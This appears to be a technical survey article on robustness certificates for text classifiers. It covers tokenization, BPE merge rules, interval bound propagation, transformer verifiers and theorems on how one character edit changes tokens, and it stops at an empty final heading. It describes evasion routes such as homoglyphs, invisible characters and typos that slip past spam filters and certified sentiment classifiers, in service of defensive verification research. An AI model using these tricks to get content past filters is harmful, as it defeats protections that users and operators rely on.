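# Robustness Certificates for Text under Typos, Unicode Changes and Alternative Tokenizations

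## From a string to a prediction, and what a certificate says about it

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as spam or legitimate. A robustness certificate is a proof that the label of a given text stays the same under every change in a stated set, for instance every replacement of a word by one of its listed synonyms. Researchers became interested in certificates because neural networks hardened against known attacks were repeatedly broken by new attacks adapted to the defense. As Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in the survey *SoK*, a proof also holds against attacks not yet invented, provided they stay inside the stated set.

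Testing is a poor substitute for a certificate, because even short texts have too many variants. The sentence "I hate this so much!" has twenty characters. Changing exactly one of them to another of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard gives 1,880 strings. Changing two gives about 1.7 million, and changing three gives about 947 million.

The neural network inside a text classifier receives a sequence of numbers that a separate program, the tokenizer, computes from the text. This creates a further difficulty, specific to text, because users and attackers change characters, while many published proofs concern only what the network does with the numbers.

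### One sentence, step by step

*Behind the pipeline* is a lesson from Hugging Face, the company that maintains a widely used library of language models. It runs "I hate this so much!" through DistilBERT, a small network trained to tell positive from negative sentiment.

A computer holds the sentence as a string of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Capital I, for example, is U+0049 in hexadecimal. UTF-8 stores each code point in one to four bytes. In the examples in *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), the letter A takes one byte, the pound sign two, the euro sign three and a double-struck mathematical A four. The sentence's twenty characters all belong to ASCII, the basic English set, so they take twenty bytes.

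The tokenizer first normalizes the string so that certain variants become identical. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows the "uncased" tokenizer of BERT, the model DistilBERT is derived from, turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". In the running example, normalization only changes the capital I to lowercase. Pre-tokenization then splits the string at spaces and punctuation marks into six pieces: i, hate, this, so, much and the exclamation mark. The main algorithm looks up each piece in the vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens, and splits any piece that isn't there into smaller ones that are. All six pieces are in the vocabulary. The tokenizer replaces each with its vocabulary number, adds a marker at each end, and outputs 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999, 102.

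The vocabulary numbers then go into the network. Its first layer is a table that gives each one an embedding, which in a small model like this one is a vector of 768 numbers. Further layers combine the eight vectors and produce two scores, 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005, so the label is "negative".

These steps differ from model to model. Given "Hello, how are  you?" with two spaces before the last word, BERT's pre-tokenizer drops the extra space, while that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, keeps it as a separate piece. The same typo therefore changes GPT-2's input but not BERT's. An engineer can't switch to a different tokenizer to make a proof easier, because the preprocessing has to match what the model had in training.

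### Vocabularies, and one word by hand

The simplest vocabulary is a list of whole words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) puts the usual size at 30,000 to 50,000 words. Every word outside the list becomes the same unknown-word symbol. A classifier with such a vocabulary cannot distinguish "haet" from "htae", so it loses information, but many misspellings also produce the same input.

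To represent rare words without that loss, Sennrich and colleagues adapted a compression algorithm, byte-pair encoding (BPE). Training starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats. The result is a ranked list of merge rules. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the rules in order of rank. Their toy example has four rules and uses a dot to mark the end of a word. The table shows these rules applied to "lower" and then to "liwer", a typo that replaces the o with the i next to it on the keyboard.

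| Rule applied | "lower" | "liwer" |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | l, o, w, e, r, · | l, i, w, e, r, · |
| r and · give r· | l, o, w, e, r· | l, i, w, e, r· |
| l and o give lo | lo, w, e, r· | no change |
| lo and w give low | low, e, r· | no change |
| e and r· give er· | low, er· | l, i, w, er· |

One wrong letter has turned two tokens into four. It prevented the second merge rule from applying, and the third could not apply without the second. A later section shows mathematically how far the effect of a typo can spread in a long text.

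BPE's output depends on the rank of its merge rules as well as on the rules themselves. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) gives an example with four rules, which merge, in this order, a with b, a with bc, b with c, and ab with c. The string "abcbcab" becomes abc, bc, ab. The second rule never applies, because the first has already merged every a that comes before a b.

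A subword tokenizer built from characters can still produce an unknown symbol when it meets a character missing from its vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, the training words contain no m, so "mug" becomes the unknown symbol followed by "ug". Byte-level BPE avoids this by starting from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of those 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens formed by merges and one end-of-text marker. Such a tokenizer can encode any string, including one with Cyrillic letters or invisible characters in unexpected places.

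A BPE tokenizer outputs exactly one token sequence for each string, its canonical tokenization, but other sequences can decode to the same string. For example, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that GPT-2's tokenizer always encodes "the" as the single token 1169, although tokens 400 and 68 ("th" and "e") decode to the same text. They also give a test for whether a sequence is canonical, which is to decode it and tokenize the resulting text again. If the new sequence differs from the original, the original was non-canonical.

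### What a certificate guarantees

Write *f* for the whole classifier, from string to label, *x* for the input string, and *N*(*x*) for the perturbation set, the set of changed strings under consideration. A certificate for *x* is a proof that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for all *x′* in *N*(*x*).

A prediction can have a certificate even if the label is wrong. A classifier that labels every input "negative" has a certificate for every string and every perturbation set, but it is useless. A sensible measure is therefore verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate.

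A common way to define *N*(*x*) is by edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The largest distance that a certificate covers is its certified radius, which can only be interpreted if its unit is known. Deleting the first space of the running example, to give "Ihate this so much!", is one edit in characters but two in words, since one word is deleted and the other replaced. Replacing the Latin a of "hate" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is one edit in code points and two in bytes. The word "character" is also ambiguous. Readers count the emoji of a face with spiral eyes as one symbol, but it consists of three code points in Di Cristofaro's breakdown and takes eleven bytes. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) define edits using a program separate from any tokenizer inside the model. In their experiments,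 this program splits text at spaces, so a radius of 3 means three word edits, however many letters change within each word.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Li and colleagues describe the task as minimizing, over the perturbation set, the margin between the score of the current label and that of the highest-scoring other label. In the running example, the margin before any change is 4.1692 + 3.3464, or about 7.5. If the minimum is above zero, no change in the set can flip the label. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large networks, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it by bounding every value inside the network, as the next section shows. If the lower bound is 0.4, the true minimum is at least 0.4 and the certificate stands. If the lower bound is −2, the true minimum might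 be −2 or it might be 3, so the verifier cannot certify the input. Such a verifier is called incomplete because it may fail to certify an input that is robust. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of a vulnerability, and low verified accuracy may reflect either a fragile classifier or a loose bound.

A statistical certificate, unlike a deterministic one, has some probability of error, which its issuer must state. Li and colleagues' definition requires a probabilistic verifier to refuse a non-robust input with probability at least 1 − *α*, for some small *α* fixed in advance. CERT-ED is of this type. Its prediction is a majority vote over copies of the text from which a random process has deleted words, and Huang and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 4,000 such copies at a confidence level of 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance that the random copies were unrepresentative.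 If they were representative, the guarantee covers every text within the radius, not just 95% of them.

### Where the tokenizer comes in

The classifier *f* consists of a tokenizer *T* and a network *h*, so that *f*(*x*) = *h*(*T*(*x*)). Suppose a verifier has proved that *h* gives the same label to every token sequence in a set *S* that contains *T*(*x*). Then *f* gives the same label to every string *x′* whose tokens *T*(*x′*) fall in *S*, but the proof doesn't cover any other string. To certify a set of strings *N*(*x*), one also needs to prove that *T* maps every string in *N*(*x*) into *S*.

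Suppose a set *S* allows the number for "hate" to be replaced by the numbers of a few synonyms, while the other seven numbers stay fixed. A proof over *S* covers a writer who chooses one of those synonyms, but not one who types "haet". Unless the vocabulary contains that misspelling, the tokenizer splits it into at least two pieces, so the sequence has at least nine numbers, while every sequence in *S* has eight. The proof is still true, but *S* leaves out some of the changes that occur in practice. The central question about any certificate for text is how many of these changes its set leaves out, and whether anyone has extended the proof to cover them.

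The tokenizer sometimes makes a proof about the network unnecessary. An uncased tokenizer turns "I HATE THIS SO MUCH!" and "I hâte this so much!" into the same eight numbers as the original, so the label cannot change. The set *S* can also contain sequences that no string produces. Berglund and van der Merwe give an example with two merge rules, one joining a with a and the other b with b. The string "ab" becomes a, b and the string "ba" becomes b, a. Combining the first token of "ab" with the last token of "ba" gives a, a, which no string produces because the tokenizer merges "aa". A verifier that includes such sequences is still sound, but it does more computation than necessary and may fail to issue a certificate because of an input that could never arise.

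### Five kinds of change

A typo changes the visible text. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". Both are ordinary tokens, and neither is closely related in meaning to "young". Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that a vocabulary learned from web pages may well include "teh" as a single token. In that case the typo doesn't change the length of the sequence, but a proof about listed synonyms covers it only if "teh" is on the list.

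A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code point, such as the Cyrillic а (U+0430) in place of the Latin a (U+0061) in "hate". An invisible character, such as a zero-width joiner (U+200D) placed between the h and the a, changes the string without changing how it looks. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format code points in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that left no visible trace, though some of these may show up in other software. Deleting all invisible characters can damage legitimate text, because some emoji, such as the spiral-eyed face, use the zero-width joiner to hold their parts together.

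*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that homoglyphs and invisible characters survived transmission over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. A perturbation set for a spam filter that excludes these characters therefore omits changes that a spammer can deliver.

The same text can have different Unicode spellings even without an attacker. The ç in "façade" can be a single code point or a plain c followed by a combining cedilla, so the word can be six or seven code points long. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines the two spellings as canonically equivalent, meaning that they should always look and behave the same when correctly displayed. (This use of "canonical" is unrelated to canonical tokenization.) A tokenizer that includes a suitable form of normalization can make the two spellings identical before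 tokenization, but Hugging Face's *Components*, the manual for its tokenizer library, lists normalization as optional.

Non-canonical tokenization is the only one of the five changes that leaves the string the same. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses typos as a comparison because a typo changes what a reader sees and a new segmentation does not. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) list several ways to segment "cat" with a leading space, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. Nobody can cause this change by typing, because the tokenizer always returns the canonical sequence. An attacker needs access to the token IDs that enter the network. A certificate over strings does not protect against someone with that access, even at a large radius, because the string is at edit distance zero from the original.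 Protection would require a proof about *h* over all the token sequences that spell *x*.

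## Proofs for word substitutions on a fixed sequence

The best-developed proofs about the network *h* concern word substitution, in which an attacker may replace each word with another from a list but can't change the number of words. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the first models provably robust to every combination of such replacements, and much later work reuses their lists, their bounds or both.

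### The allowed words

For a text *x* of *L* words, Jia and colleagues define a set *S*(*x*, *i*) of words allowed at position *i*, which always includes the original word. The perturbation set is the product *S*(*x*, 1) × … × *S*(*x*, *L*), which contains every sequence that takes one word from each set.

The lists come from word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary word vectors tend to put "good" near "bad" because the two occur in similar sentences, so Jia and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to separate antonyms. A word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours, minus any beyond a distance limit. At test time, they also used a language model to remove candidates that would make the surrounding text much less probable. An earlier attack had allowed replacements of replacements, so a word could move further from its original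 meaning with each step. Jia and colleagues prevented this by computing every list from the original text.

Even short lists of substitutes produce too many variants for any computer to try them all. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the median review has 10³¹ variants and the maximum is 10²⁷¹.

Giving neighbouring words the same vector would ensure that a replacement never changes the network's input, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours in their 50,000-word vocabulary put 19,122 words into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a classifier must tell apart to be useful for film reviews. Another 24,389 words, nearly half the vocabulary, had no neighbours, so a certificate built on these neighbour lists permits no change to them.

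### Bounding all combinations at once

A simple classifier might give each word a score, add the scores, and label the text positive if the total is above zero. For the text "good film", the allowed words are good (2.0), fine (1.5) and nice (1.2) at the first position, and film (0.1) and movie (−0.2) at the second. The lowest score at the first position is 1.2 and the lowest at the second is −0.2, so all six combinations total at least 1.0, and "good film" is certified positive. For a review of a hundred words, the same method finds a hundred minimums instead of computing 10³¹ sums.

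A neural network represents each word by a vector rather than a single score, so the verifier takes the minimum and maximum of every coordinate separately. If *φ*(*w*) is the vector of word *w*, the bounds on coordinate *j* at position *i* are

*ℓᵢⱼ* = min *φ*(*w*)*ⱼ* and *uᵢⱼ* = max *φ*(*w*)*ⱼ*, over all *w* in *S*(*x*, *i*).

These bounds describe the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all allowed words. Interval bound propagation (IBP) then carries the bounds through the network, using a specific rule for each operation to compute lower and upper bounds on every activation from the bounds on the previous layer.

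| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affine layer (a weighted sum plus a constant) | For the lower bound, combine positive weights with lower bounds and negative weights with upper bounds; for the upper bound, do the reverse | If *a* is in [1, 3] and *b* in [0, 2], then 2*a* − *b* is in [0, 6] |
| Increasing function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | Apply the function to both bounds | [−4, 8] becomes [0, 8] |
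| Product of two activations | Multiply the bounds in all four combinations; keep the smallest and largest result | If *a* is in [−1, 2] and *b* in [3, 4], then *ab* is in [−4, 8] |
| Softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1 | For the largest share, set its own score to the upper bound and all others to their lower bounds; for the smallest, do the reverse | Two scores in [0, 1] give shares in [0.27, 0.73] |

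Computer vision researchers had already worked out the first two rules. Jia and colleagues added the rules for products and softmax to handle two kinds of network common in language processing. LSTMs process a text word by word and multiply activations to control what stays in memory. Attention-based networks use softmax to compute how much weight each word gets.

The verifier uses its bounds on the label scores at the end of the network to compute an upper bound on the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, an upper bound of 0 proves that the network labels every combination correctly.

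In the softmax example, IBP's bounds allow both shares to be 0.73 at once, although two shares always add up to 1. The bounds are loose because IBP treats each activation as if it varied independently of the rest, and this slack can grow from layer to layer. The bounds for the "good film" classifier have no slack because each word affects the total only once, and "nice movie" actually scores 1.0.

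### Training on the bound

IBP proves almost nothing about a network trained in the ordinary way, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to have tight bounds. Their objective is (1 − *κ*) times the normal loss plus *κ* times the upper bound on the worst-case loss, with *κ* rising to 0.8 for IMDB. Training starts with boxes shrunk to single points and gradually enlarges them. For the IMDB convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, using full-sized boxes from the start lowered verified accuracy by about five percentage points. Adding a layer that transforms each word vector before the verifier draws the box mattered more. This layer lets training rearrange the vectors so that interchangeable words fit into a small box. Without it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% on the development set.

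The experiments used IMDB and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI the attacker could change only the second sentence. For comparison, Jia and colleagues also trained networks by data augmentation, adding four randomly altered copies of each training text. To measure robustness, they searched for variants that the network misclassifies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines altered texts. Accuracy under this attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since the search may miss some of these variants. Verified accuracy is a lower limit, since IBP may fail to certify a robust text. The table gives the percentages for a CNN on IMDB and, on SNLI, for a model that sums word vectors without regard to order.

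| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, verified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| On the IBP bound | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

An attention-based model did slightly better with data augmentation on SNLI, at 70.8% under attack, but its verified accuracy was only 1.4%.

For the CNN trained on the bound, the true share of robustly correct reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the SNLI model trained by augmentation, the share of robustly correct examples could be anywhere from 7.7% to 68.5%. Tight certificates thus depend on training as much as on the verifier. Training on the bound also lowered accuracy on unchanged texts, from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Once a network has been trained this way, certification is fast. IBP took five seconds for 1,000 reviews,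 while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

### How one changed character leaves the set

Suppose a writer replaces the first o of "good" in "good film" with a Greek omicron, which looks the same. The altered word isn't in the classifier's vocabulary, so the classifier replaces it with the unknown-word symbol. If that symbol scores −0.5, the total is −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the label flips to negative. The proof was still correct, because it covered only six word sequences and this string produces none of them.

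Jia and colleagues' IMDB models have no unknown-word symbol. They delete every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary before the text reaches the network, because the lists contain no replacements for such words and a network could have reached high verified accuracy by relying on them alone. But under this rule, the omicron removes "good" from the network's input, although readers still see it. In the toy classifier, the score for "good film" would drop from 2.1 to 0.1 and stay positive, but the score for "good movie", which has the same certificate, would drop from 1.8 to −0.2 and turn negative.

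A typo can also produce another real word. Typing f for the neighbouring g turns "good" into "food", which is in the vocabulary but not in *S*(*x*, 1). If "food" scores 0, the total is 0.1, far below the certified minimum of 1.0. The label stays the same, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

With a subword tokenizer, a misspelled word may instead split into several tokens, as "liwer" did. The certificate contains no bounds for the extra positions, and each later word moves to a position whose bounds were computed for a different word.

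A certificate holds for a set of strings if the tokenizer maps every string in the set into the product *S*(*x*, 1) × … × *S*(*x*, *L*). With an uncased tokenizer, a certificate for "good film" therefore also holds for "GOOD film", and it holds for "good films" if "films" is in *S*(*x*, 2).

An engineer with a whole-word vocabulary could try to satisfy this condition by adding the unknown-word symbol to every list. That would cover all misspellings outside the vocabulary, provided they don't add or remove a space. In the toy example, however, the lowest score at each position becomes −0.5 and the lower bound falls to −1.0, so "good film" loses its certificate. The enlarged set would still not include "food". Jia and colleagues note that IBP can in principle handle typos, but with more variants per word. In a network that reads whole words, those variants can include words with inserted or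 missing letters, because each still fills one position. In a network that reads single characters, an inserted letter shifts every character after it, so the bounds no longer match the text position by position.

### Transformers and subword tokens

Most modern classifiers are transformers. In their self-attention layers, each position takes a weighted average over all positions. Products and softmax determine the weights, and interval bounds are loosest for these operations. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier designed for these networks.

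Their perturbation set lets the vectors of one or two chosen words move up to a distance *ε* in any direction, rather than listing substitute words. All other vectors stay fixed. The region around each chosen vector is called an *ε*-ball, and the verifier searches for the largest *ε* that it can prove safe.

Where IBP bounds each activation by two numbers, Shi and colleagues bound it by two linear functions of the perturbed vectors. This preserves some of the dependence between activations. If *a* lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts *a* − *a* in [−1, 1], while linear functions cancel to give exactly 0. Products need an extra step, because *xy* is not linear. Let *x* have bounds *lₓ* and *uₓ*, and *y* have bounds *l_y* and *u_y*. Neither *x* − *lₓ* nor *y* − *l_y* can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying out gives

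*xy* ≥ *l_y* *x* + *lₓ* *y* − *lₓ* *l_y*.

The right-hand side is linear, so it is a plane below the curved surface *xy*. The same steps applied to (*x* − *lₓ*)(*u_y* − *y*) ≥ 0 give a plane above the surface.

On three-layer transformers trained on Yelp reviews, with one perturbed word, the linear bounds certified an average radius of 0.072, while IBP certified less than a billionth. To see how much larger the certified radius could be, Shi and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label. Its average distance was 1.090, so the certified radius was about 7% of that distance. For one-layer models it was 48%. These averages come from ten test sentences of at most 32 words, and the models were small and trained from scratch. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

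Bonaert, Dimitrov, Baader and Vechev made such proofs faster and tighter in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). They used a form of zonotope, which represents each activation as a central value plus multiples of shared noise variables, so activations that depend on the same variable move together rather than independently. Liao, Cheng and colleagues single out two of their techniques in *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022). One reduces the number of noise variables, and the other uses the fact that softmax shares add up to 1, so two shares can no longer both reach 0.73. The perturbation set is again a ball around word vectors, and the models have about a million parameters, according to the comparison of methods by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues in *NLP Verification* (2024).

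To reach a full-sized BERT, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, restricted IBP to a shallow part of the model. Their method, CISS, has a causal motivation. Professional critics may use more jargon and also give harsher reviews, so a classifier may learn to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker can exploit this by adding jargon to a positive one. Zhao and colleagues argue that adding random noise to the model's internal representation breaks such accidental links. The certificate itself doesn't depend on this argument. It takes three steps:

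1. A shallow CNN encoder turns the text into a vector. IBP bounds how far each coordinate can move under any allowed substitution, and from this the verifier computes a limit *R̂* on how far the whole vector can move. If two coordinates can move by at most 0.6 and 0.8, for example, *R̂* is 1.0.
2. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to the vector many times, passes each noisy copy through a decoder and BERT, and takes a majority vote.
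3. If the winning label's true share of the vote is at least *p*, a theorem about randomized smoothing guarantees that the vote stays the same when the vector moves by up to *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The text gets a certificate if this distance is at least *R̂*.

With *σ* = 1, a share of 0.99 gives a distance of 2.33 and a share of 0.90 gives 1.28. Zhao and colleagues estimated the share from 30,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence, so the certificate is statistical even though its first step is deterministic.

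CISS reached a verified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, against 68.60% and 83.81% for an IBP-trained CNN. Applying IBP to all of BERT gave no usable bound. The IBP figure for IMDB is lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, probably in part because Zhao and colleagues didn't filter the substitution lists with a language model, which left larger sets to certify. CISS also kept 74.3% accuracy on IMDB in tests against attacks that insert, delete and substitute words, but this figure isn't certified because the proof covers only substitutions.

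None of these proofs accounts for a synonym with a different number of subword tokens from the original word. Shi and colleagues treat the input as a fixed-length sequence of word vectors. Bonaert and colleagues' method likewise lets existing vectors move within a ball but adds none. Zhao and colleagues define their set word by word, and their main text gives no rule for synonyms that BERT's tokenizer would split differently.

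The omission matters when applying such a verifier directly to a subword model. Dropping every synonym whose token count differs from the original's would keep the length fixed but shrink the set of substitutions the proof covers. Running a separate proof for each pattern of token counts would cover the full set, but twenty words with two possible counts each have 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. Methods that vote over randomly substituted synonyms avoid the problem because they treat the tokenizer and the network as a single black box.

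### The embedding gap

A proof over a box or a ball holds for every vector inside it, including vectors that don't belong to any word. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between such regions and actual language the embedding gap. Every sentence has an embedding vector, but they say that usually only a tiny fraction of the infinitely many vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

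The consequences depend on how the region was built. The box of Jia and colleagues contains all the listed words by construction. The empty space between them can only loosen the bound, so it lowers verified accuracy but doesn't weaken a certificate once issued. A ball of radius *ε*, however, may contain several synonyms of the original word or none, and we can't tell which from a certified radius of 0.072. If it contains none, the certificate is true but covers no text except the original.

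Casadio and colleagues found that shrinking a ball makes it easier to verify but leaves fewer new sentences inside it. As an alternative, they generated variants of a sentence by changing its characters, words or whole phrasing, and enclosed the variants' vectors in a box, which they could rotate for a closer fit. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more new sentences, partly because they were a suitable size and partly because they had a better shape. Training the network on attacks within the boxes improved verification further.

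Their case studies were a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is a robot, and a filter for medical questions. In the robot case, a region built around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" may also contain the vector of "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which a language model produced as a paraphrase. The second sentence doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If the region contains both, a proof that the whole region gets one label would guarantee that one of the two sentences is misclassified.

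This approach has an advantage for raw strings because the vectors come from a sentence encoder, which has its own tokenizer and outputs a vector of the same length for every sentence. A typo that adds a token therefore doesn't change the number of coordinates. Anyone can run a misspelled sentence through the encoder and check whether its vector falls inside the verified box. If it does, the certificate covers that string.

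The check works for only one string at a time. The verifier analyzes just the small network of about 10,000 parameters on top of the encoder, so it proves nothing about where the encoder puts untested typos. Covering all 1,880 single-character variants of "I hate this so much!" would require encoding each one, and running the classifier on those encodings would then show whether any variant changes the prediction, without a verifier.

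### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tightened these proofs without changing their basic shape. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how fast each output of a network can change with each input coordinate, and train the network to keep these rates small. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound on curvature, the speed at which the rates themselves change. Let *Mⱼ* be the largest possible rate for coordinate *j*, *Tⱼₖ* the largest possible curvature for coordinates *j* and *k*, and *δⱼ* the change in coordinate *j*. Their central result is that an output changes by at most

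Σ *Mⱼ*|*δⱼ*| + ½ Σ *Tⱼₖ*|*δⱼ*||*δₖ*|.

This is true, but the second term doesn't make the certificate stronger. *Mⱼ* is the largest rate anywhere in the input region, so if that region has no gaps between the original and the changed input, the first sum alone limits the change. Adding a positive term loosens the bound. The experiments suggest that penalizing curvature still helps in training.

Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topic classes. This figure is the CNN's accuracy under a search-based attack, measured on 1,000 texts that it had already classified correctly. Since the CNN's accuracy on unchanged texts was 63.3%, it classified about 57% of all test texts correctly both before and under attack. Like the genetic-attack figures of Jia and colleagues, this is an upper limit on verified accuracy, and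 the 2026 paper gives no lower limit. The perturbation set again allows up to eight neighbours per word and keeps the length fixed. Bouri and colleagues leave variable-length changes such as word deletion to future work.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the planes that Shi and colleagues place around each product in a transformer. Each product has a second valid plane on each side, which fits better in some places and worse in others. A weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, so the verifier can choose the weights. Liu and colleagues' more powerful version adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin rises above zero or time runs out.

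They tested ten models with up to six layers, including versions of TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer relative of BERT, on 1,400 verification tasks, each of which changed the vector of a single word. On six-layer models, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method, but verification took longer. On short film-review sentences, the average time for a six-layer model rose from 11 seconds to about 16 minutes.

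Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their *ε*-balls may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with regions like those of Casadio and colleagues. They also list variations in tokenization among the threats that a certificate can rule out within an *ε*-ball. This is true only of variations that keep the number of tokens the same and move the vectors by no more than *ε*. The verifier represents a text as a table with one row per token, so no value of *ε* can cover a text with an extra token.

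## Theorems on how one character edit changes the tokens

If a certificate covers token insertions and deletions, applying it to strings requires knowing how many token edits one character edit can cause. The largest such number for a given tokenizer is its amplification constant, *C*. Most theorems about *C* cover only BPE's merge rules, without pre-tokenization.

### Moved boundaries and changed tokens

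A tokenizer whose only merge rule joins a with a turns "aaaa" into aa, aa. If another a is added to the front, the tokenizer pairs the letters starting with the new one and outputs aa, aa, a.

The two lists of tokens differ only by an extra a at the end of the second. But every boundary between tokens has moved. The first pair is now the new letter and the original first letter, the next pair is the original second and third letters, and the original fourth letter is left over. The same happens in a run of a million a's.

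Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, defines a measure for each of these effects. The origin ripple of an added first character is the position of the last original character whose token now covers a different stretch of text. The label distance is the edit distance between the two token sequences. In the example, the origin ripple is 4 and the label distance is 1. The label distance is never more than the origin ripple plus one, because the two sequences are identical after the last affected character. The label distance does not limit the origin ripple, as the run of a's shows.

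A certificate depends on the label distance because a network receives only the list of tokens. *C* is the largest label distance that one edit can cause. A text editor that stores the position of every token also has to update the positions that moved.

### Text added at the end and at the front

Berglund and van der Merwe proved that text added at the end of a string can change at most the last |*D*| tokens, where |*D*| is the number of merge rules. They assume that if a rule uses a multi-character piece, an earlier rule produces that piece, as happens when the rules come from training. The tokenizer can then apply the rules one at a time, each in a single pass from left to right. The first rule may merge the last old token with new text, but it can't merge across any earlier boundary, because it would have done so without the new text. Each later rule can extend the change across at most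 one more boundary.

The bound is exact for some merge lists. For example, if the rules join c with d, b with cd, and a with bcd, the string "abc" is three tokens. Adding a d to the end replaces all three with the single token "abcd".

For a real merge list, the effect is much smaller than the theorem allows. GPT-2 has 50,000 rules and a longest token of 128 bytes, so the theorem guarantees only that tokens more than 6.4 million bytes from the end stay the same. Nidhögg computed the exact figure for this merge list as 129 bytes, so an edit can't change any token that ends 129 bytes or more before it.

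Text added at the front of a string can have an unlimited effect on its tokens. In an example from Berglund and van der Merwe, three rules, in order of priority, join c with ab, ab with c, and a with b. The string "abcabc" becomes abc, abc. With a c added at the front, it becomes cab, cab, c, because the new c merges with the first ab and the next c then merges with the second. If "abc" repeats *n* times, none of the original tokens remain and the label distance is *n* + 1. This list breaks the assumption of their theorem, since the last rule produces ab and the first two use it. In random tests, Berglund and van der Merwe found that the effect often seemed to be finite, and they asked which merge lists make it unlimited.

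An edit changes what comes before the text to its right, so the effect of adding a character at the front matters for edits anywhere. Nidhögg proved that a merge list limits the label distance for one edit anywhere if and only if it limits the distance for one character added at the front.

### Boundaries in real merge lists

Nidhögg's result on boundary movement depends on an ordering condition: every rule that produces a token must come before every rule that uses it. When a merge list meets this condition, boundary movement is unlimited exactly when the list contains an effective self-pair. An effective self-pair is a rule that joins two copies of the same token, where some text has two such copies side by side when the tokenizer reaches that rule. The simplest example is the rule that joins a with a.

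Real merge lists contain hundreds of such rules. The table covers GPT-2, two later OpenAI vocabularies and Meta's Llama 3. Nidhögg derived the merge rules for all but GPT-2 from the published ranking of tokens.

| Merge list | Rules | Effective self-pairs | First one joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 244 | l with l (42nd rule) |
| cl100k | 100,000 | 305 | two spaces (1st rule) |
| o200k | 199,742 | 513 | two spaces (1st rule) |
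| Llama 3 | 127,066 | 454 | two spaces (1st rule) |

Under all four lists, adding one character can therefore change token boundaries arbitrarily far from that character. With cl100k, for example, adding a space before a long run of spaces changes which token covers each space in the run.

The effect depends on the new character. Under the first 800 rules of GPT-2, 30 of the 78 symbols cause unlimited movement when added at the front of the text, while the other 48 never affect more than the first nine symbols. The label distance can be small even when movement is unlimited, so these results do not rule out a useful certificate.

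### How many tokens one edit can change

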